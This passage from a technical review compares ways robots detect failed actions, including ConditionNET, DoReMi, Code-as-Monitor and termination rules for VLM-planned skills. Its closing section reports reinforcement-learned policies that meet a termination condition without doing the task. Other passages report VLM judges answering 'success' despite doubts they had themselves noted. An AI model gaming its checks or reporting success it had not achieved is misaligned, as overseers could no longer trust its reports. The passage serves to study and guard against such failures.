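−ln [exp(Sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ/τ)],

where Sᵢₖ is the cosine similarity between change i and description k (close to 1 if the vectors point the same way), and τ is a scaling factor that the network learns. Take a batch of three recordings and τ = 0.1. If a change has a similarity of 0.8 with its own description and 0.2 with the other two, the loss is about 0.005. If all three similarities are equal, the loss is 1.1. A second term does the same in the other direction, from each description to the changes.

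The consistency loss excludes failed recordings because the change in the scene after a missed grasp doesn't match "pick up the bottle". Training with this loss raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. Sliwowski and Lee don't report the spread in accuracy over repeated training runs, so part of that gain may be chance.

### From an answer to an alarm

The monitor detects failures by comparing the network's output with the output expected at that point in the task. "Precondition" is correct before a pick but indicates failure after it. The expected output comes from a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that determines what the robot does next.

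| Phase of the skill | Expected answer | Response to a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Pre: approach and preparation | Precondition | Halt and run the next possible action in order of priority, or wait if there is none |
| Core: the main movement | None, because checking is suspended | None |
| Effect: after the movement | Effect | Run a recovery branch, for example a retry |

Checking during the approach catches problems earlier than testing the outcome would. If somebody takes the bottle away while the arm is moving towards it, the robot can stop at once.

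Sliwowski and Lee suspend checking in the core phase because the right answer is unclear halfway through a pour or a wipe. In their trial on a real robot, this delayed an alarm. A person pulled the arm during a pour and caused a spill. The network's output changed from "effect" to "neither" at that moment, but the monitor raised no alarm until the effect phase began. Checking during a skill, as DoReMi does, is meant to prevent this delay.

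The last choice is a filter against false alarms, which counts a mismatch only if it appears in eight consecutive frames. At 30 frames a second, this adds at least a quarter of a second. The delay grows quickly as the network becomes less reliable, because a single frame with the expected output resets the count. If the network detects a failure in 90% of frames, and errors are independent, the filter takes 13 frames on average to confirm it. At 70%, it takes about 55 frames, or nearly two seconds, and the monitor misses the failure if the effect phase ends before then. The filter is good at removing isolated errors but does little against a hidden object or a misleading reflection, which can produce the same wrong output for many frames.

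An alternative is to train the network to make steadier predictions. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) supervise a monitor at every step of a short video window and penalise inconsistent predictions within and between overlapping windows. For one model, this reduced the rate of false phase changes from 15.23% to 4.95%. Their full system detected 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials of a real packing task and triggered no unnecessary recoveries.

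### Scores on familiar recordings

Sliwowski and Lee tested ConditionNET on two datasets. Another group collected the first, FAILURE, which contains 235 recordings of a Baxter robot placing, pouring and pushing things. Sliwowski and Lee recorded the second, (Im)PerfectPour, by remote-controlling a Franka arm as it picked up, poured, placed and wiped. It contains 406 successful and 138 failed demonstrations. They trained on 70% of the recordings and tested on the rest.

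Two baselines are small classifiers that use unchanged image features from CLIP and DINOv2. FinoNET uses eight frames from a whole execution to classify it as a success or a failure. TP-VQA turns each predicate in an action's symbolic description into a question for a general vision-language model.

| Accuracy at detecting anomalies | FAILURE | (Im)PerfectPour |
|---|---|---|
| ConditionNET | 89% | 97% |
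| Small classifier on CLIP | 81% | 86% |
| Small classifier on DINOv2 | 82% | 72% |
| FinoNET | 79% | 74% |
| TP-VQA | 62% | 76% |

The comparison with TP-VQA is the least informative. Its model dates from 2019, was not trained on these recordings and often failed on questions about the robot itself, such as whether it was holding something. FinoNET is also at a disadvantage because it is not given the action. The small classifiers are a fairer comparison, and ConditionNET outperforms the better of them by 7 points on one dataset and 11 on the other.

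ConditionNET is also fast enough to keep up with a camera. It has 30 million parameters and takes about 21 milliseconds to check a frame against six actions on a workstation, compared with 1.5 seconds for a general model with three billion parameters.

In the real-robot trial, the arm also failed to pick up a cloth. The network output "precondition" when the behaviour tree required "effect", and the robot tried again and succeeded. Sliwowski and Lee present these runs as examples and give no success rate, so the runs show that the loop can work but not how often it does.

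### Failures, objects and robots outside the training data

The test recordings came from the same robots and tasks as the training recordings. Later experiments, some by the same group, give an idea of how ConditionNET performs in other settings.

ConditionNET can detect that an action has had no effect, even if it never saw that failure in training, because the scene still looks as it did before. Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) tested this in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* with an empty bottle, which was absent from the training data. ConditionNET triggered an alarm only in the final phase of the pour, when there was still no juice in the glass. A second detector that monitored force and position detected the missing weight from the start.

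Over 27 failed pours, ConditionNET flagged 67% of the frames in which something was wrong, with an average delay of 0.4 seconds. That is well below its scores on the original recordings, although the measures differ. In this version the monitor no longer suspended checking. Instead, a person specified which answers were acceptable at each stage of the movement. The force and position detector, which had learned from four demonstrations, flagged 81% of those frames. It often warned before the spill, because the bottle was already tilted outside the usual region, but it missed juice dripping down the neck of the bottle, which was visible only in the camera images. Willibald and colleagues combined the two by following whichever was more confident, which raised the share of frames flagged to 88%.

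An unfamiliar task requires new training data, and a small amount may not be enough. In *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, Willibald and Lee (2025) retrained ConditionNET on 30 successful and 49 failed examples of a robot locking a special gripper onto a box. It flagged every failed test run, after average delays of 0.2 to 3 seconds depending on the failure, but also raised a false alarm in two-thirds of the successful runs. The test set was small, but the result illustrates how per-frame scores can mislead. When ConditionNET flagged a frame in a failed run, it was right at least 89% of the time, but a successful run contains many frames, and a false alarm on any one of them makes the whole run count as a false alarm.

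ConditionNET's performance on unfamiliar objects and actions has not been measured directly. The network accepts any description, and Sliwowski and Lee trained it on paraphrases so that it would tolerate different wording. But (Im)PerfectPour covers only four skills and five object names. The network must also always choose one of three answers, none of which marks an action as unfamiliar, so a monitor built on it would treat a guess like any other answer. Sliwowski and Lee did find that the network generalises poorly to new robots.

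Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Guardian*. They trained a small classifier on CLIP features, the same kind as in the table above, using a large set of robot failures. It scored 42%, 51% and 52% on executions from three real-world benchmarks it had not seen, about as well as guessing. Guardian, an eight-billion-parameter VLM trained on the same data, scored 86%, 77% and 85%. They didn't test ConditionNET, which has a more elaborate design, but the classifier's low scores are a reason to distrust high scores on recordings from a single laboratory.

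### PLanAR: a general model checks every action

A general VLM has been trained on images of far more objects than any robot dataset contains. *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check predicates without training it for the task, but the preconditions and effects are again written by hand, in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

Before each action, the VLM receives a camera image and checks every precondition separately. If one is false, it writes a new problem file with the current state and the goal, and a classical planner computes a new plan. After the action, the VLM checks the effects. If one is missing, the robot looks at the scene again and retries. When the plan is finished, a final check compares the scene with the goal, and if it fails, another problem file is written. Unlike ConditionNET, this procedure identifies which condition is false, so the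 planner can use the result.

Guo and colleagues tested the checks by having a robot put three fruits in a bowl while a person took the second fruit out of its gripper and returned it to the table. Without the checks, the robot carried on as if it were still holding the fruit. With the checks, it detected the loss and tried again. It missed, detected that too, and finished the task on the next attempt.

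The results depend heavily on the choice of VLM. On 61 recorded checks, Gemini 3 Flash was right every time, GPT-4o 69% of the time and GPT-5.2 58%. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, the robot completed 16 of 20 sorting trials. With GPT-5.2 it completed none, mainly because of faulty checks. A common error was reporting an empty gripper after a successful pick, which is when a retry does harm. Sorting three objects takes six checks, and at 90% accuracy the chance that all six are right is about 53%, although a wrong check does not necessarily ruin a trial.

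The checks are also slow, taking about five seconds each with Gemini 3 Flash. Guo and colleagues turned them off in their comparison on longer tasks and kept only the final test of the goal. Their stacking experiment suggests that this lets errors go unnoticed for longer. When a person moved a block during the first grasp, the robot never succeeded without any checks. With only the final test, it kept building the wrong tower and then had to plan how to correct it. Checks around each action caught the error early. Frequent checks are therefore most needed in tasks where each step builds on the last, and these tasks can also be long.

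Gemini 3 Flash's perfect score does not carry over to other robots and tasks. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 detectors could judge whether a recorded attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing gives 50%. Guardian reached 63%. Five specialised detectors could be compared with the general models they were built from, and all five did worse than those models.

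The detectors did well when an object's visible movement showed whether the action had succeeded, as it usually does in sorting. When success depended on contact, they performed close to chance, and none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks. They also tended to report "success" in ambiguous cases, which would make a monitor miss failures. For the cup plan, the difficult case would be fingers that touch the cup without gripping it. A force sensor might detect the missing grip as soon as the robot tried to lift the cup.

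## DoReMi: checking the plan's constraints while a skill is running

ConditionNET pauses its checks during the main movement of a skill, and PLanAR checks only before and after each action. With either monitor, a robot that drops something early in a long carry may travel far before the monitor detects the drop. *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checks throughout the skill. A text-only large language model (LLM) picks the next skill and writes constraints that must stay true while it runs. Every 0.2 seconds, a VLM uses a camera image to classify each constraint as "yes" or "no". If it outputs "no" for any constraint, the system aborts the skill and the LLM picks a new one.

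### Where the constraints come from

The robot has a fixed set of skills, such as picking up an object or walking to a place. The LLM receives the task and the steps so far, and the robot runs the skill that the LLM rates as the most probable next step. The LLM does not search over preconditions and effects, so the steps may not lead to the goal. After choosing a skill, the LLM generates the constraints by continuing the text after the word "Constraint:". The constraints are ordinary sentences, but each one works as a predicate because it is either true or false in a given scene.

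In one example, the robot has to stack a red block on a brown one and then a green block on the red one.

| Skill | Constraints from the LLM |
|---|---|
| Pick the red block | Red block in the gripper |
| Place the red block on the brown block | Red on brown |
| Pick the green block | Green block in the gripper; red on brown |
| Place the green block on the red block | Red on brown; green on red |

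The condition on the red block stays on the list while the arm handles the green one, because the rest of the tower depends on the red block. Shakey's kernels tracked earlier results in the same way, but their entries came from a proof that the plan works. In DoReMi, a condition is on the list only if the LLM writes it.

The list also mixes two kinds of condition. The red block must be on the brown one throughout the second pick, which planning languages with durative actions call an overall condition. Holding the green block is an effect of that pick and can't be true while the arm is still reaching. The published algorithm tests every constraint from the start of the skill, so a program that followed it exactly would abort every pick at the first check.

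Guo and colleagues ran the checks with BLIP-2, a fairly small VLM that answers "yes" or "no" in less than 0.1 seconds. They found narrow questions much more useful than asking for a description of the scene, because a description is often vague and may leave out the fact that matters.

### A dropped box

Suppose a robot has picked up a box and is walking ten metres to a table, under the constraint that it must keep holding the box. After two metres, the box falls. The next check comes within 0.2 seconds, and if the VLM correctly detects that the robot is no longer holding the box, the program stops the walk and adds the violated constraint to the LLM's prompt. The LLM should then have the robot pick up the box again. With a monitor that checks only when the skill ends, the robot would walk the remaining eight metres without the box and then eight metres back to get it.

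Guo and colleagues simulated this task with a humanoid robot that had a 4% chance of dropping the box in each second of the carry. DoReMi, using a VLM fine-tuned on a few images of such tasks, took 37 seconds on average, compared with 61 seconds for a system that checked only between skills but received perfect information from the simulator. Both succeeded 96% of the time, so the benefit of checking during the walk was speed.

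### Stacking with a clumsy arm

The arm experiments were a harder test of the monitor. A simulated arm with a suction gripper had to stack blocks within 20 seconds. Guo and colleagues shifted each placement by a random distance of up to 3 cm and, in some tests, gave a held block a 10% chance of falling each second. They compared DoReMi with SayCan, which runs an LLM's steps without checking them, and with Inner Monologue, which gives the LLM feedback after each skill. Each reported result comes from 48 episodes, 12 for each of four random seeds.

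| Successful stacks | No checks (SayCan) | Checks between skills (Inner Monologue) | Checks during skills (DoReMi) | Checks between skills, perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 cm of noise | 31% | 75% | 86% | 91% |
| Up to 2 cm of noise, random drops | 54% | 79% | 92% | 95% |
| Up to 3 cm of noise, random drops | 21% | 34% | 55% | 64% |

In the hardest setting, DoReMi succeeded in 55% of episodes and Inner Monologue in 34%, but the two methods differed in more than timing. Inner Monologue used the same VLM to describe the scene, and the vague descriptions made replanning difficult. Perfect feedback at the same moments raised its success rate to 64%, so accurate feedback seems to matter more than frequent feedback in stacking. With 48 episodes, each rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap between 55% and 64% could easily be chance, while the gap between 34% and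 55% probably isn't.

The time savings on the arm were small because its skills are short. With 2 cm of noise and random drops, DoReMi took 14.5 seconds, compared with 15.3 for a method with perfect feedback between skills. When the arm moved a single block with a 30% chance of a drop each second, the times were 3.3 and 4.0 seconds. Guo and colleagues measured time only where success rates were high, so they give no times for the hardest stacking test.

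Longer skills give a continuous monitor more to do, as the humanoid's results at the highest level of disturbance show.

| Simulated humanoid | No checks | Checks between skills | DoReMi | DoReMi, VLM trained further | Checks between skills, perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past obstacles | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Carry a box | 42% | 46% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Collect food items | 18% | 21% | 37% | 91% | 96% |

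The obstacle task gives the clearest evidence for checking constraints while a skill is running. Obstacles appear while the robot is walking, so even a perfect check at the end of the walk would come too late to prevent a collision.

The food task depends much more on the quality of the VLM. Its scenes contain several objects, and without further training BLIP-2 answered 35 of 138 test questions incorrectly. After training on 128 labelled images from five demonstrations, it answered seven incorrectly. On a real humanoid, the same training raised the success rate from 20% to 90% in collecting food and from 20% to 80% in stacking. In these trials, the models ran on remote computers and exchanged data with the robot only once a second.

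### The arithmetic of repeated checks

A 20-second skill with a check every 0.2 seconds has 100 checks. If each has a false-alarm rate q and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰.

For q = 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm during the skill is 63%. With two constraints per check, the robot asks 200 questions and the chance rises to 87%. To keep it at 5% with one constraint, the VLM could raise a false alarm only about once in 2,000 checks.

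Repeated checks make missed detections less likely. If the VLM misses a dropped box in a quarter of images, and the errors are again independent, it misses the box three times in a row in only 1.6% of cases. A rule that aborts on a single "no" therefore catches nearly every dropped box, but it also raises many false alarms.

Real errors are not independent, because two images taken 0.2 seconds apart are almost identical. If the robot's arm hides the box in one image, it probably hides it in the next. As a rough model, suppose the VLM's answer stays the same for five seconds at a time. The 100 checks then amount to four independent ones, and the chance of a false alarm falls from 63% to 4%. The VLM still gives one wrong answer per 100 checks on average, but the wrong answers now come in runs of 25.

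Guo and colleagues don't define which answer counts as "positive" in their error table, so DoReMi's false-alarm rate after training could be either 3% or 6%. In the food task, a 35-second run has 175 checks, which should produce between five and ten false alarms on average, yet the robot succeeded 91% of the time. Perhaps the errors were concentrated in a few difficult scenes. A false alarm may also do little harm if the LLM picks the same skill again and the robot keeps walking.

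Long runs of errors are harder to repair than scattered ones. Replanning doesn't help if the robot looks at the same scene and gets the same wrong answer. ConditionNET's filter, which requires eight mismatches in a row, removes isolated errors but not a run of 25. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* later pools successive readings, but pooling cannot remove an error that all the readings share.

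Correlated errors also remove most of the protection against misses. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes a test in which an object slipped out of a gripper during transport. VLMs without a memory of earlier steps consistently misread the empty gripper as a successful placement. Repeating the check would probably give the same answer. Different information would help, such as a record that the robot was holding the object and had not yet reached the destination.

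### How good is one answer?

DoReMi's VLM dates from 2023, and later models are better, but even Gemini 3 Flash reached only 77% in FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of the second-best detector, Gemma-4-31B-it. The model often named the detail in doubt and then answered "success" anyway. In one attempt, the gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. The model answered "success" even though only one of its three camera views made the grapes look held and the other two showed them on the table.

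A majority vote of the three best detectors reached 78%, only about two points more than the best one alone, at roughly three times the cost. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome gave a similar gain. It corrected 223 of Gemini's verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

FailBench covers finished attempts, so its error rates do not apply directly to checks during a skill. Mid-skill checks are harder in one respect, because an unfinished action can look like a failed one, but they are easier when the constraint is as simple as holding a box. If the bias towards "success" also appears in these checks, the VLM would raise fewer false alarms and miss more drops.

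Guardian, the VLM that Pacaud and colleagues trained on robot failures, has the same tendency. On their own test sets, it recognised 91% of successful actions and 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of failures in which nothing had moved, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Its balanced accuracy in FailBench was lower, at 63%. The scores are close on the recordings the two studies share, and the drop comes from FailBench's other sources.

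Guardian compares images from before and after an action, which takes 4.3 seconds if it writes out its reasoning. Even if it were as accurate on unfinished skills as on finished ones, it could complete only four checks in 20 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, four independent checks have a 31% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A version that answers without written reasoning takes 0.68 seconds and is slightly less accurate.

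Pacaud and colleagues also measured how such errors affect a robot's work. A real robot arm put food in a box, arranged fruit and stacked cups while a VLM checked the plan and each completed step. In half of the trials, a person moved an object or swapped it for a wrong one. They built Guardian from the untrained VLM in the table.

| Successful trials out of 60 | No checks | Untrained VLM | Guardian |
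|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 34 | 28 | 44 |
| Disturbance by a person | 9 | 25 | 38 |

The untrained VLM helped when something went wrong but made results worse otherwise, presumably because its false alarms interrupted runs that would have succeeded. A mediocre monitor is therefore worth having only if the skills fail often enough without it.

### Turning constraints into code

A stronger VLM would reduce the errors but take longer to answer. *VLCP* (2026) queries a large model every 50 control steps to rewrite the robot's control program. Querying more often would catch failures sooner, but the median query takes 18.8 seconds, so the ten or so queries in an episode already take about three minutes.

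*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses the large model only at the start of each subgoal. GPT-4o lists the constraints that must hold during the subgoal separately from those that must hold at its end, which removes the ambiguity in DoReMi's list. A segmentation model then finds the relevant parts of the objects in two camera views, and the system uses depth data to represent them as a few points, lines or surfaces in space. Finally, GPT-4o writes a short program that tests the constraints from the positions of these shapes.

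If a robot is carrying bread in a pan, for instance, the program can test whether the distance between a point on the bread and one on the pan stays constant. It can also measure the pan's angle and report a violation if it exceeds a tolerance such as 15°. Tracking software updates the positions while the robot moves, so the checks run continuously without further calls to GPT-4o. The angle test can also prevent a failure, because the pan tilts before the bread slides out.

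Zhou and colleagues compared their system with DoReMi and Inner Monologue in a stacking task similar to the original one. They rebuilt both older systems with GPT-4o and ran 60 episodes per setting.

| | Checks between skills (Inner Monologue) | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of a drop at each step | 75%, 43 s | 77%, 34 s | 88%, 25 s |
| Up to 3 cm of placement noise | 40%, 58 s | 40%, 54 s | 63%, 37 s |

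DoReMi still saves time here compared with checking between skills, but its advantage in success rate has almost vanished. This fits the earlier suspicion that much of the original advantage came from better questions, since both systems now use a much better VLM. Zhou and colleagues blame DoReMi's remaining failures partly on false alarms. In one run, the green block was on the red one and the robot was about to pick up the blue one. GPT-4o wrongly reported that the green block had moved, so the robot repeated a completed step.

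False alarms can make a robot succeed less often than it would with no monitoring. In a simulated tea-pouring task, the robot's control method succeeded in 10% to 20% of runs without DoReMi, depending on the disturbance, and in none with it. A teapot's tilt is hard to judge from a single image. With Code-as-Monitor, the method succeeded in 30% to 50% of runs. The tea-pouring figures come from only ten runs per setting. In another simulator, adding DoReMi reportedly lowered the success rate by exactly 3.3 points on each of six tasks. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree so exactly, so that comparison deserves little weight.

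In tests on a real robot arm with a many-jointed hand, a person moved objects during the grasp or took them out of the hand. Code-as-Monitor succeeded in 95% of 240 trials and DoReMi in 74%. The gap was largest for transparent objects.

Checks written as code can still make correlated errors. If GPT-4o picks a bad tolerance or the segmentation model marks the wrong part, every check until the end of the subgoal repeats the mistake. Zhou and colleagues run each branch of the program before the robot starts, which catches code that crashes but not code that measures the wrong thing. Their system also misses failures without visible movement, such as a gripper that pulls at a drawer in the wrong direction.

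### Learning what must stay true

In both systems, a language model chooses which conditions to check. *Symskill* takes them from demonstrations instead. Its predicates describe the position and orientation of one object relative to another, or of the gripper relative to an object. The system fits a normal distribution to the relative poses in the demonstrations and counts a predicate as true if a new pose is close enough to the average. For each skill, the "maintain conditions" are the predicates that stayed true throughout the demonstrated movement. When one of them becomes false during execution, the robot replans from the current state.

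Five minutes of a person playing with kitchen objects produced some sensible conditions. For example, the lid must stay on the dish rack while the robot puts something in a pan. If somebody puts the lid back on the pan, the condition becomes false and the robot can remove the lid before it continues.

Other conditions came from coincidences in the demonstrations. Whenever an object was picked from the red plate, the white plate also held an object, so the system learned this as a condition for the pick. If a person cleared the white plate during the movement, the monitor would raise a false alarm. Because the predicate is also a precondition, the planner might even try to put something back on the white plate first. More varied demonstrations would help, because one successful pick with an empty white plate removes the condition.

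In simulation, *Symskill* succeeded in 85% of 120 trials on household tasks, compared with 65% without monitoring and replanning. The gain was largest where the robot had to hold on to something. Success at moving an object from a cabinet to the counter, for example, rose from 40% to 100%. Opening a drawer always worked, with or without monitoring. The simulator supplied the exact position of every object, so these figures show what the method can do with good information. On the real robot, motion-capture cameras supplied the positions during the demonstrations. In an ordinary kitchen, the readings would be less accurate, and the repeated checks would again produce false alarms.

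Checking maintained conditions also misses failures in which the robot stops making progress without violating any condition. If a robot carrying a box gets stuck against a cupboard door, it is still holding the box, so every check correctly returns "yes".

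## Hierarchical robot agents: detecting that a skill should have ended

A robot stuck against a cupboard door keeps running its carry skill until something ends it. A wrong rule for ending skills can cause two errors. In a premature termination, the robot treats a skill as finished even though it hasn't achieved its effect. If pick(cup) ends this way, the planner adds holding(cup) to its state, and the robot goes to the sink and tries to place a cup it isn't holding. In an overrun, the skill continues after achieving its effect. For example, the arm keeps moving above the cup after placing it in the sink. The symbolic state is still correct, but the next action can't start, and the extra movement may knock the cup over.

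Overruns are common in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and an instruction into robot movements. In *From Knowing to Doing Precisely*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a VLA that completes its task but keeps moving until it reaches the step limit, so the run counts as a failure. They stored camera images from the ends of successful runs and stopped the robot when its current image closely resembled one of them. On one set of simulated tasks, this change alone raised the success rate from 83.2% to 85.6%. Their method compares whole images, so a small cup in the wrong place might barely affect the similarity score.

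### Interrupting a skill when something else is better

Reinforcement learning has a classical result about when to end a skill early. Sutton and colleagues consider an agent with a fixed policy for choosing options. For each state s and current option o, Q(s, o) is the expected total reward from continuing o to its natural end and then following the policy. V(s) is the expected total reward from choosing a new option immediately. The agent interrupts its option whenever

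Q(s, o) < V(s).

They prove that this never lowers the expected reward from any state, and that it raises the expected reward wherever an interruption has some chance of occurring. Suppose the agent uses the new rule for one option and then returns to its old behaviour. Runs without an interruption stay the same. In the others, the agent replaces a continuation worth Q with a new choice worth more. Using the rule once therefore can't reduce the expected reward, and the same argument applies to every later option.

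In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open area using controllers that each lead to a landmark. If it follows every controller to its end, it takes 600 steps. If it can interrupt them, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, while the shortest route takes 425. The extra computation is small because the agent already has the values from planning. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends interruption to agents that maximise their average reward over time.

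The proof requires correct value estimates. If each estimate can be off by up to ε, the agent may switch when continuing is worth almost 2ε more, and it can repeat this mistake at every step. A robot with noisy estimates might turn back and forth between a cup and a plate and bring neither. An overrun is a missed interruption, and a premature termination is a switch based on a wrong estimate.

Robots that use a language model as their planner usually have no such values. The model picks the next command from images and text, so the robot needs some other rule for ending the current command.

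### A timer, a detector and a forecast

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, compared three such rules at Google DeepMind. In their hierarchical agents, a VLM is the planner and a VLA is the skill. The system first turns the camera images into a text description and adds it to a memory. The VLM then writes a single command, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and the VLA moves the robot until the termination rule returns control to the VLM. These agents have no symbolic plan with stated preconditions and effects, because the VLM writes one command at a time, but the termination rule serves the same purpose as in a symbolic system.

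The simplest rule is a timer that returns control to the planner every eight seconds. The second is a success detector, a VLM that judges whether the robot has carried out the command. Under the third, the planner predicts how long each command will take as it writes the command. Each figure below comes from 1,000 simulated trials, 200 on each of five tasks, with a two-minute limit per trial.

| Termination rule | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
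|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-second timer | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Duration predicted by the VLM | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

The rule made little difference on short tasks, which need only one command. On long tasks, where the robot has to handle several objects in one trial, predicted durations did worst. Hu and colleagues think this is because the VLA's movements vary from run to run, so the VLM can't accurately predict how long they will take.

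The timer did surprisingly well for a rule that ignores the robot. Its advantage is that an expired timer doesn't imply success or failure, so the VLM looks at the scene again and can repeat the command if the banana is still on the table. Hu and colleagues found that long intervals caused many trials to run out of time, since a 30-second timer allows only four commands in two minutes, while an eight-second timer allows 15. They recommend four to eight seconds. Shorter intervals generally worked a little better but needed more calls to the VLM.

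Besides images, the success detector received information from the simulator that a real robot would lack, including which objects were touching. Its instructions counted a pick as complete only if the object was touching the gripper and not the table. A camera often can't determine this, so the detector's results are roughly an upper bound on how well it would do in a real kitchen.

The paper also gives two different results for the eight-second timer on long tasks. A comparison of memory lengths includes the same set-up, with identical results for short and reasoning tasks but 58.2% for long ones. One of the two figures is presumably a mistake. If 58.2% is correct, the detector had no advantage over the timer on long tasks.

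### When the detector is wrong

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the detector's answers at error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. In one series they introduced false positives, where the detector reports success for an unfinished command, and in another false negatives, where it misses a success. Neither kind of error did any harm at 10%. At the higher rates, false positives drastically reduced the robot's success rate, while false negatives had only a moderate effect.

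Part of the difference arises because, as with DoReMi, checks are repeated. A single false positive ends the command, while a false negative has to recur at every check to keep it running. The consequences also differ. After a false negative, the robot keeps working on something it has already done. After a false positive, the planner treats the command as complete and moves on. That is worse than an expired timer, which doesn't indicate whether the command is complete.

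Hu and colleagues warn that their result for false negatives may be too favourable, because they drew each error independently. A real detector may repeat the same error at successive checks, and the skill can then run on for a long time. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) reports such a delay on a real robot, in a run where the evaluator was slow to recognise that the robot had put down some bread, which held up the next subtask. FailBench found that VLM judges tend to answer "success" in doubtful cases. That tendency would produce mostly false positives, which did more damage than false negatives in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

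A common safeguard is to require several positive predictions before moving on. *RMBench* (2026) uses a small classifier and switches to the next subtask after eight positive predictions. Unlike ConditionNET's filter, which resets after a contrary prediction, this counter adds up all the positive predictions since the subtask began, so isolated false positives accumulate. If 2% of steps produce a false positive, the counter reaches eight after about 400 steps on average, even if the robot has achieved nothing.

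### How much of the gain comes from termination

Hu and colleagues also combined the best choice for each component and compared this system with a simple hierarchy and with a VLA that received the whole task as one instruction. Each simulated result again comes from 1,000 trials. The real robot had to put 15 fruits on plates of the matching colour over five trials.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Real robot |
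|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |
| Simple hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |

The two hierarchies score 26.5 points apart on long tasks, but they differ in four ways. The best combination uses a success detector instead of a timer, a VLM that reasons before it answers, descriptions of which objects are touching, and lessons from earlier trials. Separate tests suggest that the detector accounts for only a small part of the gap. When each feature was changed on its own on long tasks, the detector added 5.0 points, reasoning 5.3, lessons from earlier trials 7.6, and contact descriptions 13.5. These gains sum to more than the gap, so they must overlap.

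The table's 80.9% for reasoning tasks and its standard error both match the earlier result for the success detector to two decimal places. That may be a coincidence, or one number may have been copied from the other experiment.

The test on the real robot is more realistic because the success detector had no contact information. The best combination clearly outperformed the VLA alone, but it beat the simple hierarchy by three fruits, which could easily be chance. In one recorded run, the robot misplaced a fruit and later corrected the mistake, which is possible only if the planner observes the scene again.

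### SEES: working out which skill failed

Engineers can also use a termination rule to identify which skill to improve. *SEES* (2026) divides a household task into subtasks and adds a termination head to the VLA, a small network that takes the features the VLA uses to compute its movements and outputs the probability that the current subtask is complete. The head learns from demonstrations with marked completion frames, while the VLA stays unchanged. The training target rises gradually from 0 to 1 over 32 frames around each mark, because the exact moment of completion is somewhat arbitrary.

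When the probability is at least 0.95 for three steps in a row, the robot drops its remaining movements and starts the next subtask. If this does not happen before the step limit, the subtask counts as failed. SEES attributes each failed run to the first subtask that blocked it and ignores the later ones because the robot never reached them.

Identifying which skill failed depends on detecting accurately when each skill ends. If the head wrongly signals that the robot has picked up a knife, the robot moves on with an empty gripper and the placement fails. The engineers would then retrain the placing skill, even though the error occurred during picking.

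The paper includes an audit of 243 subtask attempts from 100 runs of two tasks. The simulator determined the true outcome of each attempt, and both the termination head and a general VLM with 32 billion parameters judged the same recorded movements.

| | Termination head | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| First failed subtask correctly identified | 92.0% | 45.0% |
| False-success rate | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Average timing error | 10.8 steps | 112.6 steps |

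The head had an advantage because it had learned from demonstrations of this kind of task and the VLM had not. The VLM's timing error also combines late and missed detections, because a success that a rule never reported was counted as reported at the step limit. During the audit, the simulator, not the head, determined when to move on. The audit therefore does not show how much a wrong decision by the head would have disturbed the rest of the run, and *SEES* cautions that it does not establish better success on whole tasks.

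Whole-task results without retraining were mixed. On multi-step tasks from the original training data, dividing the task and adding the termination head lowered success from 10.2% to 9.5% with one VLA and from 20.4% to 17.6% with another. This is probably because the VLAs had learned these tasks as continuous movements and now received separate instructions with stops in between.

The benefit came from using the failure counts. SEES takes the subtask that fails most often, restores simulated scenes from just before it began, and trains the VLA on it by reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the two VLAs reached 13.1% and 21.8%. The choice of subtask made a large difference in a test on one task, scrubbing a cutting board. Two rounds of training on the most frequent failure, first scrubbing and then navigation, raised success from 9 to 32 of 50 trials. The same amount of training on randomly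 chosen subtasks raised it to only 14.

### Policies that learn to fool the stopping rule

During this retraining, SEES checks the simulator's state to decide whether the robot has succeeded, using a test written by a language model instead of the termination head. *ReinforceGen* (Zhou, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains why a learned classifier is a risky source of reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the robot reaches states that were absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier will wrongly classify some of them as successes. The policy then receives a reward for reaching those states and learns to reach them more often, so an error that was rare at first can become the robot's normal behaviour.

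They therefore trained each skill against a hand-written termination condition, but a skill could still exploit that condition. In one task, a robot grasps a square nut and then puts it on a peg. After reinforcement learning, the simulated robot met the grasp's termination condition almost every time, but its success at the second stage fell sharply. Many of the grasps evidently met the condition without being firm or well placed enough for the next skill.

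Their remedy takes the rest of the task into account. A second network estimates p(s), the probability that the whole task will succeed if the skill ends in state s. The new rule accepts an ending only if the handwritten condition holds and p(s) is above 0.4:

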